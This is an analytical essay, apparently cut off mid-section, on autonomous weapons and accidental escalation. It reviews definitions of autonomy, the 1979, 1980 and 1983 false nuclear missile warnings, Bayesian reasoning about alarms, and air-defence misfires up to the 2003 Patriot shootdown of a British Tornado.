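# Autonomous weapons and accidental escalation: machine errors in peacetime and the verification of a ban

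## Autonomous weapons, peacetime postures and accidental escalation

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades, mainly to shoot down missiles and shells that arrive too fast for a person to aim at. Many are kept ready in peacetime as well as in war, on ships and around bases, as are the radars and satellites that watch for missile launches. An error in one of these machines can look to another state like an attack. If it leads to fighting, the result is accidental escalation, which is a move towards war, or to a higher level of war, set off by an event that nobody in authority ordered.

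Suppose a frigate is on a routine peacetime patrol in a strait that two rival states use. The ship's close-in gun, its last defence against missiles, is in automatic mode because a missile skimming the waves would leave the crew only seconds to react. A patrol aircraft from the rival state flies in low to photograph the ship, as its crews do most weeks. A tracking fault assigns the aircraft the speed and heading of an incoming missile, and the gun fires. The frigate's officers realise within a minute that something has gone wrong, but the rival's commanders know only that a warship has shot down their aircraft.

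### What makes a weapon autonomous

Most discussions start from the American definition. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs these weapons in the US forces, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...", where "engage" means attack. The 2012 version said "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted the missing word, but its removal barely changes the meaning, since the glossary still defines an operator as a person.

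Academic writers usually describe a weapon's autonomy by a person's place in a decision "loop". With a human in the loop, a person must select the target and order each attack. With a human on the loop, the machine can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody supervises the attack. The US Congressional Research Service also calls this "full autonomy". A remotely operated weapon, such as a drone whose pilot fires every missile, has a human in the loop even though it has no crew aboard.

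Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 essay, roughly equates "in the loop" with the Pentagon's category "semi-autonomous" and "on the loop" with "operator-supervised". It gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. Anduril has marketed the drone as having an operator on the loop, yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. So one machine can fall into either category, depending on its settings and its users' orders. Someone who took the drone apart might therefore find that it can attack alone, but find no evidence of an order forbidding this.

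The line between "automatic" and "autonomous" is not firm either. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, use "automatic" for defensive weapons on ships, trailers or fixed mounts that repeat pre-programmed actions, within tight limits, against objects. They reserve "autonomous" for weapons that will operate for long periods in open and changing surroundings, against many kinds of target, including people. By this definition, no autonomous weapon was operational when they wrote. But they concede that autonomy develops along a continuum, and that some "automatic" defences already behave in ways one might call autonomous, for instance by firing back at the source of incoming fire.

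The US Navy's Phalanx, a 20-millimetre close-in ship gun with its own radar, shows how hard it is to separate automatic weapons from autonomous ones. In automatic mode it searches the sky, picks out an object whose speed and course fit a threat, tracks it, fires, checks the result and stops. Every step follows preset rules and the gun does not learn, so "automatic" seems the right word. But no operator picks the target. The gun selects it from everything on its radar, and the air around a ship is hardly a controlled setting, since airliners, friendly helicopters and rival patrol aircraft all pass through it. Under the Pentagon's definition, the Phalanx in this mode is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. The Congressional Research Service points out that the American categories depend on what the operator does and hardly at all on how sophisticated the machine is.

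Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, observe that this broad wording covers missile interceptors, missiles that home on radar emissions and even landmines, some of them decades old. The Pentagon explicitly excludes mines from its directive. Lundgren and Wood consider the wording's breadth a weakness in debates about new technology, but it is an advantage for studying accidents, because a rival whose aircraft has been shot down will not care how old the software was. In 2017 Britain's Ministry of Defence used a narrower definition, reserving "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent", which allowed it to state that it had no fully autonomous weapons. In 2026 the United Nations' expert group settled on its own definition, which covers only lethal systems.

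### What stands on watch in 2026

No public register lists which automated weapons are armed on a given day, and navies rarely publish which mode a ship's guns are in at sea, so the official evidence is indirect. Three senior Pentagon officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service. The Department of Defense waives this review for operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, aircraft, vehicles and bases against sudden or massed attack. There is more reason to keep these weapons switched on in peacetime than any others. The waiver covers only "materiel" targets, but in ordinary military usage that includes piloted aircraft. It also extends to weapons guarding uncrewed vessels, which have no crew to protect.

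Such weapons are already in service. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) described deployed US weapons that operate autonomously across every function of an attack. The Phalanx is standard equipment on American surface warships, and the larger Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems also have automatic modes.

Nuclear warning and command networks are also partly automatic. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, dates much of this automation to the 1960s. His starkest example is the Soviet system Perimeter. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not answer, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and launch rockets to transmit the order. Historians disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it, so it is weak evidence about the systems in use today.

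American policy is moving towards more automation. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego asked the defence secretary what would offset the risks of any revision that compressed testing or curtailed human judgement (Gallego, 2026). The deadline passed in early September, and a draft by Lundgren and Wood dated 3 November still quoted the 2023 text. In a memo of 28 September, the Pentagon set a ten-day target for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons and told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use, according to ExecutiveGov's summary, *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo did not change the rules on using these systems, and the summary does not show how many of them can fire unaided. The Pentagon also plans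 a separate Autonomous Warfare Command with an initial capability by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Targeting doctrine shows the same trend. Bloomberg's reporters read a revision approved in April 2026. Their account, published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes an expected shift from humans "in the loop", who initiate action, to humans "on the loop", who monitor action that artificial intelligence (AI) initiates. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That may well be accurate, but it may not apply to the Phalanx, which follows fixed rules and which few people would call AI.

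### From an error to a war

Strategists sort escalation by what the people in charge intended. In deliberate escalation, a leader orders an action knowing that the other side will see it as escalation. Inadvertent escalation also begins with a deliberate act, but the person responsible did not expect the other side to see it that way. For example, a captain might sail closer to a coast to get a better radar picture, and the coastal state might take this as preparation for a strike. In accidental escalation, nobody in authority ordered the event. The frigate's case is mixed, because the captain ordered the automatic mode but nobody ordered the shot. If the rival retaliates, it will do so on purpose, so even an "accidental war" requires someone to make a decision.

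How dangerous an accident is depends on the situation in which it happens. Horowitz defines strategic stability as a condition in which rival states see no need to start or escalate a war unless they deliberately choose to. War remains possible, but not because states feel pressure to strike first. Crisis stability is the narrower condition in which neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. Altmann and Sauer cite a 1985 definition from the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, under which a weapon was destabilising if it added to the incentive to attack in a crisis, particularly to attack quickly, before there was time to gather reliable information. They add a second dimension, arms-race stability, which depends on whether one side's deployments provoke the other to build more.

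An accident needs four steps to become a war between states that did not want one:

1. A machine errs.
2. The error produces an alarm or an attack.
3. Another state misreads what has happened.
4. That state responds before anyone has found the error.

A false missile warning works slightly differently, because the machine's own users are the first to misread it. They may put forces on alert, and the rival then sees the alert but not its cause.

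Testing is the obvious defence against the initial error. The Department of Defense requires realistic tests against an adapting enemy, new tests after software changes, and monitoring once a weapon is in service. Its broad definition of failure includes jamming, decoys, bad interfaces and unanticipated situations. But it requires only that unintended engagements, which are attacks on people or objects the operators did not mean to target, be reduced to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. Some errors will therefore get through even if everyone complies, and compliance is patchy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible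 AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Not all ten projects were weapons, and some were at an early stage.

A person, or at least a restriction on the weapon's use, can keep a machine error from leading to an attack. A human in the loop can decline to fire. A human on the loop has to notice the mistake and act in time, which is harder. Commanders can also leave a gun in manual mode when no threat is near, or confine it to a set area and period. When an alarm sounds, someone can doubt the warning, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when he reported a missile warning as a malfunction. But militaries cut people out of these decisions because, in Altmann and Sauer's words, there may be "not enough time for humans to react", so the human check is weakest for the fastest weapons.

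Information can prevent the misreading. The frigate's government can telephone, admit the error and offer its records. If the two navies already have a procedure for incidents, the call will reach someone who knows how to handle it. Horowitz suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement for this purpose, modeled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea. An apology alone proves little, because a state that had fired on purpose might offer the same one. The circumstances are better evidence, since a lone shot from a ship that then stops and lowers boats does not look like the start of a campaign.

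Time to deliberate can keep an incident from escalating, but a nuclear crisis allows very little. Altmann and Sauer estimate that enemy warheads would arrive in 10 to 30 minutes, and a state that fears losing its own missiles may feel it has to launch them before then. Horowitz argues that much depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, because a government that is sure of it can wait and has less reason to hand dangerous decisions to machines. He acknowledges that nobody yet has the evidence to test this. After a conventional incident, ministers may have hours or days, unless the forces nearby are also automated and respond on their own.

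### Automation bias

Much of this relies on a person overruling a machine, and people are not especially good at that. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead a person to act on a false alarm, or to miss a real problem because the machine gave no alert. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They gave students a simulated flying task with reliable gauges, and gave some of them an automated aid that was usually but not always right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students who had it missed the event far more often than those who had only the gauges. When the aid gave wrong advice, many followed it even though the gauges contradicted it. The students were not trained watch officers, and the finding does not give an error rate for any real weapon.

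Horowitz traces the bias to overconfidence and expects it to change over a technology's life. Early on, users overestimate a system and stop looking for its errors. Later, they can come to distrust it even though it has become reliable. For missile warning, he worries that engineers would have to train a detection algorithm on simulated data, because there is no large body of real nuclear attacks to learn from, and that an officer who trusted the algorithm too much might not do what Petrov did. Distrust is also a risk, since an operator who has seen many false tracks may dismiss a real one. An operator's trust needs to match the machine's actual record, but there is very little record for rare events.

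### Can organisations prevent such accidents?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the Three Mile Island reactor accident, the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are unavoidable in hazardous systems with two properties. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect one another in ways the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot quickly understand. The second is tight coupling, which means that one step follows the next with no slack in which to intervene. In a system with both, small failures will sooner or later combine into a large one, however careful the staff are. More safety devices may not help, because each adds parts that can interact.

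A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied organisations that seemed to prove otherwise. Aircraft carriers and air-traffic control centres run dangerous operations all day with very few disasters. The group found that in these organisations leaders put safety first, crews trained constantly, backups covered for failures, and junior staff could halt an operation. Their explanation became known as high-reliability theory.

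Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two schools against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose US nuclear forces because they looked like the high-reliability school's best case, with ample money, strict discipline, layers of backup and no accidental war. His archival research turned up a series of close calls. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure on the fence that turned out to be a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm across the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the wrong klaxon, which ordered nuclear-armed interceptors into the air. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

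Backups also caused trouble. The Air Force kept a B-52 bomber circling near the early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that its crew could report whether a loss of contact meant an attack or a broken cable. In 1968 a bomber on this duty crashed close to the base with nuclear weapons on board. Had it hit the radar and had a weapon gone off, commanders would have seen the signs they expected from a Soviet first strike. Sagan also found that units played down their mistakes to avoid blame, which made it hard to learn from them. He concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better.

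La Porte objected that his group had described how certain organisations work and had never promised freedom from accidents. Sagan's evidence is also ambiguous in a way that more archival records would not resolve, because in every close call something failed and something else prevented an accident.

The disagreement depends largely on whether safeguards fail independently. In a hypothetical case where each of the four steps above has a safeguard that independently fails one time in ten, all four fail once in 10,000 errors. If a crisis raises each failure rate to one in two, all four fail once in 16 errors. Volk Field is a small example of a crisis weakening a safeguard. Commanders had told pilots there would be no practice alerts during the crisis, so the pilots took the klaxon to mean war.

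## False missile warnings in 1979, 1980 and 1983

Nobody has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so every warning of one has been false. Declassified American documents describe the false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 almost minute by minute. The record of the Soviet alarm of September 1983 is much thinner and consists largely of what Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, said years later.

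*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes how the American system worked. Satellites detected the heat of rocket motors, and ground radars then tracked the missiles. The two kinds of sensor respond to different physical effects, so each could be used to check the other. Their data went to NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air-defence command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD sent its analysis to three command posts: Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and that centre's backup in Maryland. These three also received some signals directly from the satellites and from the radars that scanned for submarine-launched missiles, so their duty officers could compare NORAD's analysis with part of the original data.

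When something suspicious appeared, the command posts conferred. The lowest level was a missile display conference between duty officers. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people and could order steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have included the president, but nobody had ever convened one. In 1979 the command posts held 1,544 display conferences for events that posed no threat and another 78 for detections that might have.

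Officials had little time to confer. A missile launched from the Soviet Union would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast could take far less. After a false report of a submarine launch off Oregon, the White House aide William Odom wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*.

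### November 1979: a simulated attack on the live display

On 9 November 1979 a test scenario of a Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning display. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwarded an explanation that Defence Secretary Harold Brown had written for President Jimmy Carter. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was simulated, and the system automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. A later posting by the National Security Archive, which collects declassified records, puts the total at 1,400.

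Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the sensors had not detected the attack shown on the display. The satellites were working but had detected no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine missiles. Brown wrote that a threat assessment conference dismissed the warning less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes between the appearance of the test data and NORAD's assessment, possibly because it starts counting earlier.

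By then at least ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Crews in the underground launch centres for Minuteman missiles had received a preliminary warning, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Kimball (2019) writes that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. Brown had reason to reassure the president, but he wrote his memo within two weeks of the event. His account is also compatible with PBS's, since missile crews can receive a warning without a change in their alert status.

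NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation reached the regular display. NORAD's commander never found out exactly how. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape a distortion. Hartinger (1980) reported that investigators could not reproduce the failure in four months of tests, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had erred. The Air Force then built a separate test centre for $16 million. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the alarm, but the request had failed for lack of funds.

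News of the false alarm also reached Moscow, apparently through the press. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the incident was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The American reply called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Nobody in Moscow had mistaken the American reaction for an attack, but the exchange did little to reassure either side.

### June 1980: a faulty chip

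The next failure began on 28 May 1980 with a six-second fault. SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles and the backup centre's showed 9,000, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter. The numbers disappeared before anyone acted, and NORAD began a technical investigation.

The fault returned in the early hours of 3 June and lasted about half an hour. The times below come from Brown's memo, Hart and Goldwater's report, and Budura's NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications* (1980).

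| Minutes after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 (about 2:26 a.m. in Washington) | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| Under 2 | SAC sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 | After clearing for a time, SAC's screen shows 2,020 long-range missiles launched from land |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles; its duty officer calls a display conference |
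| About 24 | The Pentagon officer calls a threat assessment conference |
| About 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 32 | The conference ends, and SAC ends its alert a minute later |

SAC telephoned NORAD soon after the first missiles appeared, and NORAD had no sign of a launch. Air Force staff later told Hart and Goldwater's investigators that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. At one point the Pentagon's screen showed 220 missiles as having already landed.

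Even so, the military reaction continued. SAC started its bombers' engines because its procedures required this even on ambiguous data, so that the bombers could escape a real attack. The Pentagon officer called the threat assessment conference, Hart and Goldwater write, "as a way of terminating the incident". But standing instructions also applied to such a conference, and the Pacific Command launched its aircraft in response. People ordered these movements and no weapon attacked anything, so a rule requiring human control of every attack would have made no difference.

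A faulty chip and a bad design caused the error. To check its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route, so it never showed the false missiles, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending to the other command posts.

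A fact sheet that Carter saw on 5 June, attached to a memo by his national security adviser, Brzezinski (1980), still listed the cause of the 3 June alarm as undetermined. NORAD tried to reproduce the error by running its computers as it had that day, and succeeded on the afternoon of 6 June. SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6 and the backup centre's showed 2,020. A software patch meant to catch the error failed to stop it, and SAC again sent its crews to start their engines. The next day Brown told Carter that the fault lay in one small computer. Investigators later blamed a 46-cent chip, but in July Brown admitted that NORAD could not make the chip fail again in tests.

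*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, put more weight on the lack of checks on outgoing messages than on the failed chip. That seems right, because any cheap chip may eventually fail. NORAD changed the format of the test message and installed a display of outgoing warnings. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's warnings with direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews. These changes dealt with the known fault, but GAO found in 1985 that false events had not stopped.

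Robert Gates, a former White House official, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski received a 3 a.m. call reporting about 250 Soviet missiles, then a second call raising the number to 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone Carter, a third call reported that the warning was false. Gates blamed exercise tapes, which suggests the 1979 alarm, but Kimball dates the call to 3 June 1980. The June alarm better fits the hour and the jump in numbers, so Gates may have merged the two.

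Official assessments of the danger differ. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way been close to unleashing nuclear war, while GAO wrote that the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis. Both could be right, since many further decisions stood between starting a bomber's engines and launching an attack, but American officials could not control how Soviet officers read the alert. When journalists asked whether the alert could set off a chain reaction, a defence official said only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

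### September 1983: the Soviet satellite alarm

Petrov commanded an early-warning bunker south of Moscow on the night of 26 September 1983 (Forden, Podvig and Postol, *False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000). It was a tense time, with the United States preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe and NATO organising an exercise. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader by then, had said in a speech as head of the KGB that the agency's main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike (National Security Archive, 2018).

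Shortly after midnight, the satellite system showed one American missile rising and then four more. The system had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). Petrov, a software engineer, knew its weaknesses unusually well because he spent most of his working time refining its programs.

Petrov decided that the alarm was false. According to *Physics Today*, his main reason was that the system reported only five missiles, while he expected a real American strike to open with a barrage. He also distrusted the new satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual. The radar evidence was weak at first, because real missiles would have taken some minutes to come within range. In a 1999 interview with David Hoffman of the *Washington Post*, Petrov said that he had decided after about five minutes and that the decision was partly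 a guess.

The usual explanation for the 1983 alarm is that sunlight reflected off high clouds at an unusual angle and the satellite system registered the glare as rocket flames. The Soviet Union never published its investigation, so it is unclear how long the engineers took to work this out.

Petrov made a difficult judgement under pressure, but he had no power to launch anything. *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) gives the popular account of the night, in which he was supposed to alert his superiors for an immediate nuclear response and may have saved the world by not doing so. Even after such an alert, the general staff would have had to assess the report, the political leadership to authorise a response, and missile crews to carry it out. Meanwhile, the radars would have had time to pick up any real missiles.

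Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He told Hoffman that an automatic alert had already gone to the general staff because the launches had appeared in such quick succession.

Historians disagree about what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack. Some think frightened leaders with only minutes to decide might have ordered a launch. Others think Soviet commanders would not have fired on satellite data alone. The answer depends partly on how frightened the leaders were. The National Security Archive's documents show that senior people in the intelligence services, the military and the Politburo feared a Western first strike that year, though to varying degrees. Simon Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that later writers exaggerated the scare. Petrov's report probably reduced the risk of a disaster, but the evidence does not show that he alone prevented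 a nuclear war.

### What an alarm is worth

Petrov and the American officers had to judge how likely it was that an alarm meant a real attack. Bayes' rule gives the answer from three quantities: the chance of an attack before the alarm, called the prior, the chance that the sensor detects a real attack, and the chance that it raises a false alarm:

P(attack given alarm) = (detection rate × prior) ÷ (detection rate × prior + false-alarm rate × (1 − prior))

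Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack in any given hour is 1 in 10 million, and that a sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 hours without an attack. Over 10 billion hours, the sensor would detect 990 of 1,000 attacks and give about a million false alarms. About 0.1% of its alarms would therefore be caused by real attacks.

Now suppose a crisis raises the hourly chance of an attack to 1 in 10,000. With the same sensor, about half of all alarms would be real. So officers who dismiss an alarm in a quiet year might reasonably take an identical one very seriously in a crisis.

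A second sensor can greatly change the result if it fails independently of the first. Two such sensors with the same error rates would both give a false alarm in only 1 of every 100 million hours. If both give an alarm in peacetime, the probability of an attack is about 91%.

A fault shared by both sensors removes most of this benefit. Suppose one in ten of each sensor's false alarms comes from such a fault. The fault alone would set off both sensors once in 100,000 hours, a thousand times as often as independent errors would. If both gave an alarm in peacetime, the chance of a real attack would then be only about 1%.

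| What the sensors show | Probability of attack in peacetime | Probability of attack in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm, no second sensor | 0.1% | 50% |
| Two alarms, independent sensors | 91% | 99.99% |
| Two alarms, one in ten false alarms shared | 1% | 91% |
| Two alarms, all false alarms shared | 0.1% | 50% |
| One alarm, independent second sensor silent | 0.001% | 1% |

In June 1980, displays at both SAC and the Pentagon showed missiles, but one faulty computer was feeding both, so the Pentagon's display provided almost no additional evidence of an attack. The fault happened to produce different numbers in different places, which made the officers suspicious. The simulated attack of 1979 was more coherent, and the best evidence against it came from the satellites and radars. In a crisis, if an independent sensor detects nothing, the probability of a real attack falls from 50% to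 1% (last row of the table). This holds only if the sensor would already have detected a real attack, so the lack of radar detections gave Petrov little information in the first minutes.

The assumed rate of one false alarm every 14 months is plausible. NORAD told Hart and Goldwater that equipment faults produced false information perhaps two or three times a year. The prior is much harder to defend, because nobody can measure the hourly chance of a nuclear attack. SAC's reaction could make sense even if the probability of an attack was only 0.1%, because starting a bomber's engines is a minor step compared with losing the bomber on the ground. But if the rival sees bombers preparing to take off, it may raise its own estimate of the chance of an attack.

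### Machine learning in early warning

The satellite warning system of 1980 already used pattern recognition, comparing the heat that satellites detected with earlier recordings of Soviet missiles. Engineers would give a learned classifier many examples labelled as launches or harmless events, and a training program would adjust it until its answers matched the labels. Nobody would write its rules by hand, so it might be hard to explain why a particular signal had set off an alarm.

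Test launches provide real examples of single missiles and small salvos, but engineers would have to simulate a mass attack, as Horowitz points out. The classifier could then learn quirks of the simulation that a real attack would not share. If test data leaked onto the live system, as in 1979, the classifier might rate it as more likely to be an attack than it would rate a real attack.

The lack of attacks also makes the classifier hard to test. To be 95% confident that it detects at least 99% of attacks, engineers would need about 300 independent examples without a single miss, and simulated examples would prove only that it detects simulated attacks. False alarms are easier to measure because engineers can run new software on years of stored sensor data. But they would need about 340 years of data without a false alarm to show, with the same confidence, that false alarms occur less than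 once in a million hours. Stored data may also contain no example of the next unusual event like the glare of 1983.

An adversary who could alter the sensor data might exploit these weaknesses to hide an attack or invent one. Researchers have shown that small, deliberate changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it. Hart and Goldwater raised a simpler version of this problem in 1980, when they asked whether the duty officers could have handled a real attack that came after false data. If one classifier interpreted data from both the satellites and the radars, a single deception could corrupt the interpretation of both, even though the sensors are physically independent.

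Better software could also prevent false alarms. In 1980 a simple program could have blocked any warning that did not match the sensor data, and NORAD later added checks of this kind. A classifier trained on years of data on sunlight, clouds and rocket tests might recognise glare that hand-written rules missed. It could also compare data from many sensors faster than a person can, giving officers more time to think.

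Fewer false alarms would make each remaining alarm more credible. In the example above, suppose better software cuts the false-alarm rate tenfold, to 1 in 100,000 hours. An alarm would then mean an attack about 1% of the time in peacetime and about 91% of the time in a crisis. The lower rate is a real improvement, but officers would have good reason to trust the remaining alarms, on top of any automation bias, and pledges of human control over nuclear launch would not help them identify the false ones. They would still need a direct view of sensor data that had not passed through the suspect computer, as the officers of 1979 and 1980 had.

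## Air-defence weapons that fired on the wrong target

The officers who received the false missile warnings had some minutes to question them, and several more people would have had to act before a launch. An air-defence weapon is already loaded and ready to fire, so it can shoot down an aircraft before anyone has questioned an error about what is on the radar.

### Accidents in exercises and training

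On 4 June 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yuugiri shot down an American A-6E Intruder during an exercise about 1,600 miles west of Hawaii. The Intruder was towing a target for the ship's gunners, but the Phalanx gun hit the aircraft instead. Both aviators ejected, and the Yuugiri picked them up. A Japanese navy official suspected a mechanical problem that day, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996). In October Japan's Defense Agency attributed the shootdown to human error, according to the same newspaper's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996). The agency's investigators found that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire before anyone had contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and they faulted the captain for missing the mistake.

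Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173*, an unofficial reconstruction, suggests why an early order mattered. The aircraft was flying at 340 knots, and the target, only two metres long, was 5.5 to 6 kilometres behind it, so the target would have passed any given point about half a minute after the aircraft. Both had the same speed and course, which the Phalanx uses to select what to track. The officer's mistake, which the investigators identified, was to release the gun too early. He did not choose to shoot at the Intruder, and the gun evidently tracked the first object that met its criteria.

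The cause of the second accident is still in dispute. On 4 October 2001, Siberia Airlines Flight 1812, a Tupolev flying from Tel Aviv to Novosibirsk, crashed into the Black Sea during a Ukrainian missile-firing exercise in Crimea, killing all 78 people on board. The Interstate Aviation Committee, a Moscow-led air-safety body, concluded that a Ukrainian S-200 missile had hit the airliner. The missile missed its target drone, homed in on the airliner and exploded about 15 metres above it, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Tupolev Tu-154M RA-85693, Thursday 4 October 2001*.

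Ukraine at first denied that its missile was involved. The head of its security council then conceded that the cause could be "an unintentional hit" by an S-200, as ABC News' *Russian and Ukrainian Officials* reported, and the government paid the victims' relatives $15.6 million, according to the Kyiv Post. But a Kyiv appeals court held that the committee had not proved its case, without deciding what had caused the crash. In The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Court Decides Missile Not Behind Crash*, the government's lawyer, Andriy Kozlov, objected that the committee's documents gave launch times that differed by up to a minute, and that the metal balls in the victims' bodies varied more than those in a real warhead would.

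A missile remains the most likely explanation, but why it flew at the airliner is less clear. An S-200 missile homes in on radar energy that a ground station bounces off the target. Kozlov pointed out that parts of the committee's report described a loss of control over the missile, while another part described a radar following the airliner until the warhead exploded. A loss of control suggests a technical fault, whereas the radar account suggests that the operators were pointing their radar at the wrong aircraft.

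The third accident was a mechanical failure, if the official inquiry is right. On 12 October 2007, a twin-barrelled 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers on a South African training ground at Lohatla. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) described a "wildly swinging computerised" gun that sprayed hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty. The defence minister, however, told parliament that all eight guns on the range were in manual mode, in which the crew aims the barrels and clamps them in position (Lekota, 2007, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*). He said technicians had just repaired a stoppage on the gun at the right-hand end of the line. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung left and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots in under a second.

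*Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reports that a board of inquiry found a break in a part connecting the hand drive's selector lever to the gearbox that turns the gun. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The board and the police both ruled out software and negligence. Richard Young, who ran a defence electronics company, disagreed about negligence. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) quotes his view that end-stops, which limit how far a gun can turn, were not in place. Outsiders could not check his claim against the board's report, because the army completed it but did not publish it, according to *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (Mail & Guardian, 2008). Either way, the gun was not selecting targets, so the accident is poor evidence about the dangers of autonomous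 targeting.

In both the Japanese and the South African cases, early reports pointed to the wrong cause, and investigators took more than three months to announce a better explanation. If a rival shot down its aircraft, a government would have to decide how to respond long before then.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented failures of supervised automation happened in war. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. A Patriot battery has a radar, a control van and several missile launchers. An operator must authorise each attack in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

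*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to intercept nuclear warheads at the edge of space. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since before it entered service. He argues that Safeguard's logic was reasonable for a nuclear war but unsuited to lower altitudes, where a battery has to distinguish missiles from many aircraft. The Army initially told units not to use the automatic mode. But in the Gulf War of 1991 they used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, because a ballistic missile arrives too fast for a person to work through every step of an interception. The Army regarded the results as a success and came to rely on the mode.

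Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry, attributes the mistake partly to the classification rules. The rules covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, although Iraq was the only enemy, and were so broad that a jet coming in to land could satisfy them.

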